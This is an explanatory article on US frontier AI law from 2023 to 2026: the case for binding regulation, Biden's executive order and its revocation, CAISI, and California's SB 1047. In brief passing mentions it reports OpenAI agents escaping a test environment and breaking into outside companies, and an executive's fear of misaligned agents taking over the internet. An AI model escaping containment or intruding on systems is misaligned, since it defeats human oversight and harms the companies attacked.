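# US Frontier AI Legislation, 2023 to 2026, and Whether Binding Law Was Available to Constrain Developers

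## The claim that only law can bind AI developers, and how the record can test it

Frontier AI legislation in the United States consists of the orders, bills and statutes that single out frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. President Joe Biden placed the first federal duties on these companies by executive order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own statutes, but Congress has not. At the end of November 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal legislation as largely stalled, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers in January.

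A dispute over whether AI companies can restrain themselves underlies this legislation. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage). Critics argue that companies will abandon any such promise under commercial pressure, and that only binding law can constrain them. Binding law here means a rule that public authorities enforce and that a company cannot drop by its own decision. The critics' argument is useful in practice only if American legislatures can pass such laws.

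### The argument, premise by premise

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley made the best-known version of this argument in *The Economist* in May 2024. Both had left OpenAI's board after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. They concluded that a company cannot reliably govern itself under pressure to make a profit, and they called on governments to start making rules. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told a Senate subcommittee that September that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

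The argument starts from the premise that competition and investors reward the developer that moves fastest. The people who control a developer's own safety rules feel that pressure and will relax the rules once they become expensive. Law applies to all the rivals at once, and officials outside the companies enforce it. The conclusion is that only law can constrain frontier developers.

According to the testimony, even a well-meaning developer has reason to hurry, because training needs billions of dollars in capital and scarce researchers go to whichever company looks hottest. Toner said that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do beforehand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that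 no single company was in a position to slow down alone.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose whether to slow down for safety work or to race. A developer that races wins the market if its rival slows down and avoids losing it if its rival races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that both slow down. A law that fines developers for racing changes the incentives for both at once. A private agreement might do the same, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

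Investors add to the pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked Anthropic share prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even under this pressure, companies can evidently make some sacrifices for restraint. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The argument that only law can bind developers needs just the weaker claim that companies will not keep making such sacrifices while their rivals do not.

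It is easier to check whether companies relax their own rules, because they publish them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model crossed a set level of dangerous capability, and implied that it would pause if it could not apply them. In February 2026 the company released a third version that dropped the pause and turned the hardest measures into recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained publicly that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone.

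That is close to what the critics had predicted, but the promise Anthropic gave up concerned the future and was weaker than many readers had believed. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept every safeguard already in place, and that the old policy had long allowed it to loosen its rules if a rival moved ahead without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. OpenAI's commitments also depend on what its competitors do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms that the risk landscape has changed, announces the adjustment and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

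Giving a special board control of the rules has not solved the problem either. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) reads OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as a sign that even a socially minded board struggles against investors, in this case Microsoft and Thrive Capital. The episode is imperfect evidence, since the board's public explanation concerned Altman's candour and not a particular safety rule, but it does show that a board with full formal authority could not uphold its decision. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the general tendency "amoral drift", and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, quoted in Board Agenda, says that no corporate planner has yet found a watertight way to prevent it.

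Law is supposed to differ from voluntary commitments in two ways. It can bind developers that have not agreed to it, and an outside body can enforce it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a voluntary scheme produces "a floor that binds only the signatories". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that under such commitments no institution can compel a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. Another reason for law does not depend on racing between developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that frontier AI creates negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the developer. Even a developer with no competitors would tend to spend too little on safety, because others would bear much of the damage from an accident.

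American law, however, binds only companies that operate in America, rather than all rivals at once. At most, a statute removes the competitive disadvantage of caution among those companies. Axios reports that US developers and officials fear slowing down would let China take the lead, as openly released Chinese models close the gap. Toner told the Senate in 2024 that China was far from overtaking the United States and that well-targeted regulation need not slow American innovation, but her estimate of the gap is now more than two years old.

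The word "only" is the hardest part of the conclusion to defend, since other outside forces exist, such as insurance. An insurer that will pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could pool their risks through an industry body, as nuclear power companies did. A serious accident would damage public trust in every developer, so all of them gain from one another's caution. But each would rather leave the precautions to the others, and the paper treats this as an argument for a government mandate. Compulsory insurance would itself require a law, so this alternative is much closer to the critics' position than it first appears.

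### Who accepts the argument, and who rejects it

Academic writers had reached a similar view before the OpenAI board crisis. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and proposed either a supervisory authority that could punish violations or a licence requirement for releasing frontier models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and asked why anyone should let the industry police itself when Amodei's own company was winning that race.

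The Trump administration has taken the other side. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that the president called "morally binding". Basu reports that the president praised the industry's "self-policing" and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but told reporters the pact was only a start. In 2024, OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley had made a similar argument against SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, saying the industry should regulate itself or wait for Congress. After the governor vetoed the bill, an article in Lawfare said those two options were probably the same.

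Another objection is Amodei's view that competition can also improve safety, which he calls the "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, which gives the idea some outside support. But these frameworks are documents that each company can rewrite. Amodei does not offer the race to the top as a replacement for law, and he proposes federal legislation in the same essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that his proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

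Some writers accept that developers face commercial pressure but doubt that law is the remedy. One Lawfare article warns that governments may become the most dangerous actors if they enter an arms race, and that the unusual risks of AI make conventional regulation hard. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes two older worries: regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily (the Collingridge dilemma). For these reasons, Anthropic at first asked only for transparency rules. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release.

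### Necessary, sufficient, available

People often conflate three questions about binding AI developers by law. The first is whether law is necessary, meaning that nothing else will restrain frontier developers. The second is whether it is sufficient, meaning that a law in force will restrain them. The third is whether it is available, meaning that a legislature can enact a law that lasts and has substantive requirements, and that officials can enforce it in time to matter.

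A failed bill is evidence about whether binding law was available, not whether it was necessary. A veto leaves the commercial pressure on companies unchanged, so any need for a rule remains. Evidence that law was unnecessary would have to show companies keeping expensive promises for years while their rivals made none and no legislation was threatened.

The number of statutes passed doesn't show how much they constrain developers, since a bill may pass because it asks for little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic credits voluntary policies like its own with helping to inspire such laws. The laws go further than voluntary policies because a company can no longer choose to stop publishing. Yet a developer could comply on the first day without changing how it builds or releases its models. Showing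 that a law constrained a developer requires evidence of something the developer did, delayed or gave up because of it.

Whether binding law is available also affects what companies promise. Anthropic cited slow government action as one reason for rewriting its policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund respond that a company that believes this is a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. If law is necessary but unavailable, Toner and McCauley may be right about the companies, but policymakers would still have no remedy.

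### How the legal instruments work

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. An order creates no new powers, so an agency can place duties on a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute allows it. The 2023 order, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers.

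A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the relevant states, both chambers must approve the same text before the governor can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, but in California this takes two-thirds of each chamber, and as of 2024 they had not done so in more than forty years. New York's governor often signs a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a set of agreed changes that the legislature enacts afterwards. A state statute covers companies that do business in the state, wherever they are based, so a large state can in practice set a rule for much of the national market.

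Federal statutes are harder to pass. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Democratic control from January 2027 makes it easier to bring a bill to a vote, but President Trump can still veto it.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress can set a federal floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which overrides them. It can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years without creating any federal duty in their place. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, but can tell the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,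 the legislative framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

### What a compute threshold measures

Lawmakers also have to say which models a rule covers. Most of the laws use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually 10^26. Several laws then reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenue.

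Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. ("Useful" matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data; this rate is about 40 per cent of the peak for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip from 2023 onwards.) Together the chips perform

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second.

Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 12.5 million seconds, so the training run crosses the threshold after about 145 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would take 29 days.

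The number of training operations is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. But it is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve models without a major new training run, and a threshold that counts only the original training could miss those improvements.

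### Five tests of availability

Whether binding law is available breaks down into five tests, and a measure can pass several of them and still fail to constrain anyone.

| Test | What the measure has to do | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Get through the legislature and past the governor or president | A governor vetoes a bill that both chambers have passed |
| Survival | Outlast changes of government, lawsuits and preemption | A new president revokes an order on the first day in office |
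| Content | Require something a developer would not otherwise do | A statute orders companies to publish a safety policy but lets them choose everything in it |
| Enforcement | Give officials the staff, information and penalties to act on a breach | A regulator has no staff able to check a developer's reports |
| Timing | Take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent | Testing duties begin a year after the dangerous model is on sale |

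The more a bill would burden developers, the more reason they have to fight it, and a sponsor can often get it passed by removing the burdensome parts. A run of enacted bills may therefore reflect what the sponsors gave up as much as the strength of the movement for regulation.

A measure that sounds strict can fail in both content and enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models on time.

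Supporters of regulation sound least confident on the test of timing. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is one executive's estimate, and his company has a stake in the rules. If he is right, the Congress that convenes in January 2027 would have about two to eight months to act.

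### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires reports from frontier developers.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- 22 May 2025: The House passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
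- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, with a chapter amendment to follow.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic removes the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy.
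- By June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order that modestly enlarges the federal role in frontier AI.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers.
- July 2026: AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
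- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes five principles for federal legislation.
- December 2026: Frontier AI bills remain before Congress.

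## The federal executive order of October 2023 and its revocation in January 2025

The first federal duties on frontier developers grew out of voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their systems. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists the main ones. The companies would carry out new security testing, treat model weights as core intellectual property, develop watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

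The companies also agreed to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their systems, which means attacking or trying to misuse them to find weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did this, so the promise probably required little change from them. No authority could punish a company that broke it.

### What section 4.2 required

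President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The AP report in Fortune (2024) described it as mostly concerned with the government's own use of AI and with standards that might encourage commercial adoption. The duties on developers are in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports and cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the authority.

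The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards before release.

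Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The 20,000 chips that would need 145 days to reach the general threshold would pass the biological one in about three and a half hours. The order does not explain the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and presumably the worry was that such a model could help someone design a pathogen.

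Developers above these thresholds had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** current and planned training runs, and the physical and computer security protecting them.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held them, and how the company guarded them against theft.
- **Safety tests:** the results of red-teaming, and anything the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The government would therefore learn about sites large enough to train a covered model in about a month, as well as about the models themselves.

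The companies had promised in July to run safety tests. The order made them report the results but did not plainly require them to do the testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they "had conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence people or events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to send.

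Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Section 4.2 did not allow officials to set a minimum safety standard or stop a release. A developer whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon had to report the result, but could release the model the next day without breaching the section. NIST's guidelines were meant to encourage "consensus industry standards", and the order did not require developers to follow them. The order's effect on frontier developers depended entirely on what officials or the companies did with the information.

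### The legal doubts

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to get industry to supply what the military needed. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and Title III provides loans and subsidies to expand production. Biden's executive order instead relied on Title VII's power to gather information, as Lawfare explained in February 2026. This power allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

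In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. Mehra started from the Act's purpose, which is to secure the supply of essential goods. The Act defines "national defense" by a list of programmes, including military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents had mostly used it for physical shortages. Gerald Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to order ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mehra thought that disclosures about AI training had no real connection to production or stockpiling, and doubted that the order would survive in court.

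When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it argued that makers of military aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The department said the government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, whether an enemy could steal or disable them, and whether they might help an enemy make weapons.

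Commerce has the stronger argument on the text of the statute. The Act expressly allows industry studies, and Congress widened "national defense" to cover critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mehra also takes several of the order's supposed aims, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI content, from its general opening sections, whereas section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra's objection is more persuasive against the permanent rule. Asking companies every quarter, with no end date, about the safety of products they sell mainly to civilians starts to look like regulation presented as a survey. The order ended before any court ruled on the question.

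Even under the government's interpretation, the power to collect information could support little more than reporting requirements. A president who wanted to set safety standards or hold back a dangerous model would have needed another source of authority, and broad rules on AI would have required legislation from Congress.

Biden's use of the Defense Production Act had one lasting effect. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, Lawfare judged that the 2023 order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all. But Lawfare also thought that Hegseth probably had in mind Title I, which is much stronger than the power Biden used, and that Biden's demand for reports did not show that using Title I against Anthropic would be lawful.

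### What the government carried out

The Commerce Department met its deadline on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. The bureau later confirmed it had collected the information. The answers are confidential business information under the Act, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether officials acted on them. The bureau also noted that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", which suggests the first reports were mostly about models still being planned or trained.

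Testing developed separately, through agreements with companies. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after Biden signed the order. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Government staff could examine models directly instead of reading a company's account of its own tests. But either company could have refused, and the institute could not delay a launch.

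The bureau's proposal to make reporting permanent appeared in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) on 11 September 2024. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
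2. The bureau would send back questions on security, model weights and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company that stopped doing covered work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

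The proposal dropped the order's condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, but raised the required speed of the connections between its machines. It left biological models to a separate survey. It defined training to include fine-tuning after a model's original training, which partly addresses the concern that a compute threshold misses later improvements.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

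Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without a final rule in place. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the proposal still listed at the "final rule stage" in September 2025, nearly eight months after Trump revoked the order it was based on. A 2026 agenda summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules, though the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The bureau seems to have let the proposal lapse without announcing a decision against it.

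### The revocation and its reasons

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it "on Day One" (Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge, claiming that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. According to Fortune, the investor Marc Andreessen, who supported Trump, criticised the compute threshold and feared that heavy regulation would hold America back while China advanced. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, worried that premature rules would entrench the largest companies. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer also objected to the method, saying the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

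Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. The stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and AI appeared only in the title of the revoked order.

Trump explained the revocation three days later in a replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). It made America's "global AI dominance" federal policy and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Until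 they could do so, agencies were to grant companies every available exemption. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), described Biden's requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership.

Biden also wanted America to lead in AI, but unlike Trump, he thought oversight would help it do so. In his order, he described AI as holding "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and argued that the country had to manage the dangers to enjoy the benefits.

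The charge of excessive burden is hard to accept for section 4.2. The reporting duty fell on at most 15 wealthy companies and required little work, at least by the bureau's own estimate. Critics may have been more concerned about what would follow, since the Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds and the information might have led to stricter rules. The complaint about ideology does not fit section 4.2 either, because nothing in it concerned a model's political views. It fits other parts of the order better, such as the commitment to advance "equity and civil rights". The Biden administration put safety reporting in the same document as civil rights, labour and consumer policy, which gave opponents of any one of these a reason to revoke them all.

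### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The institute survived the order's revocation, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the release, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quoted Lutnick complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He also promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

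The institute kept much of its work under the new name. CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for malign foreign influence in US adversaries' AI systems. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, and credited support from both parties and industry.

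Only the voluntary part of Biden's policy therefore survived. Companies had reasons to keep working with government testers, who could draw on expertise in weapons and security that most developers lack. The arrangement gave officials no power over the companies. Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing new models was also voluntary.

### Whether a statute would have lasted longer

Executive Order 14110 failed the test of survival because it was revoked in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. While it was in force, its reporting duty was binding law, because companies could not opt out and the Defense Production Act makes a wilful refusal to answer a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The duty partly met the test of content, because developers had to tell the government about training plans and security measures that they could otherwise have kept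 secret. But they could comply without making a model any safer, and there is no public evidence that any developer changed or delayed a release because of the order.

A statute containing the same duties would have been much harder to remove. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in January 2025, seven short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill, so they would have needed Democratic votes to repeal it. Trump's revocation of the order left intact the president's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act, and a later president could send out the same survey again. But a statute with an expiry date lasts only if Congress keeps renewing it. Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and by February 2026 had extended it only through September 2026.

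Finishing the reporting rule in late 2024 would have helped less. The Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel by simple majority regulations issued in the last months of the previous administration, and Republicans controlled both chambers of the new Congress.

A law can also have little effect without being repealed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation controlling exports of advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formalise the rescission until 19 November 2026, so the rule formally remained for 18 months with little effect. A hostile administration could have treated a reporting statute similarly, by raising the thresholds if the law allowed it, or by leaving the reports unread. To prevent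 this, Congress would have had to write the thresholds and duties into the statute itself and give someone outside the administration the right to enforce them.

Republicans controlled the House throughout Biden's last two years in office, and Congress passed no law on frontier AI in that time, so an executive order was his only option.

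## California's SB 1047 and the veto of September 2024

While federal officials were collecting reports under Biden's order, California legislators debated a much stricter bill. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups formally sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener told startup founders that California had to act because he had no confidence that the federal government would. Both chambers passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

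### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set two tests for a "covered model". Its training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. For chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the two tests meet at a rental price of $1.44 an hour:

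10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69.4 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 69.4 million = $1.44

SB 1047 covered a training run just above 10^26 operations only if it cost more than $100 million, so the bill would not cover such a run if chips became cheap enough. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, was to reset the compute threshold every year, but it could not lower the $100 million minimum, which rose with inflation. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, complained that nobody could reliably work out an "average market price", which would leave developers at the mercy of regulators. The bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate, which partly answers that complaint.

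A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that fine-tuning apparently counted only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 5 × 10^25, and stay outside the bill despite a total of 1.4 × 10^26.

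The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which was the bill's version of catastrophic risk. The term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
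- other harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty applied to training runs and to copies under the developer's control, but not to copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it each year and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal.

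Before release, the bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

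The bill's strictest provision prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if it posed "an unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The ban also applied to a company's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, a supporter of the bill, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it. The release ban went further because a company could violate it even while following its own policy.

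The bill did not require an official to approve a release, however. The developer would make the first judgement about what risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could challenge it in court. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

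The bill would have let the attorney general seek fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, much less than the $500 million of damage that counted as critical harm. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and the bill put no limit on those.

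The bill would have protected employees who reported concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, even about dangers that broke no law. Developers could not have stopped them from reporting or retaliated against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI as a governance researcher, told CalMatters that he had seen a violation of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly.

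### The August amendments

Legislators amended the bill ten times, and some of the changes made it stricter. In June, the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed outside audits and a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the regulator. The committee also recommended wider whistleblower protection, after employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for it.

The August changes mostly went the other way, and many followed a letter from Anthropic. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators rewrote it around deterrence. The state would require each company to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but would not dictate its contents. If weaknesses in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that safety methods were too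 new for officials to prescribe, and said it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

The committee adopted the resulting changes on 15 August, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table shows the main changes and who had asked for them.

| Earlier version | Final version | Who had asked |
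|---|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance and receive developers' certifications | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks, under a nine-member board | Anthropic, and others worried about bureaucracy |
| False certifications carried the penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | Anthropic; startup founders had warned of jail for developers |
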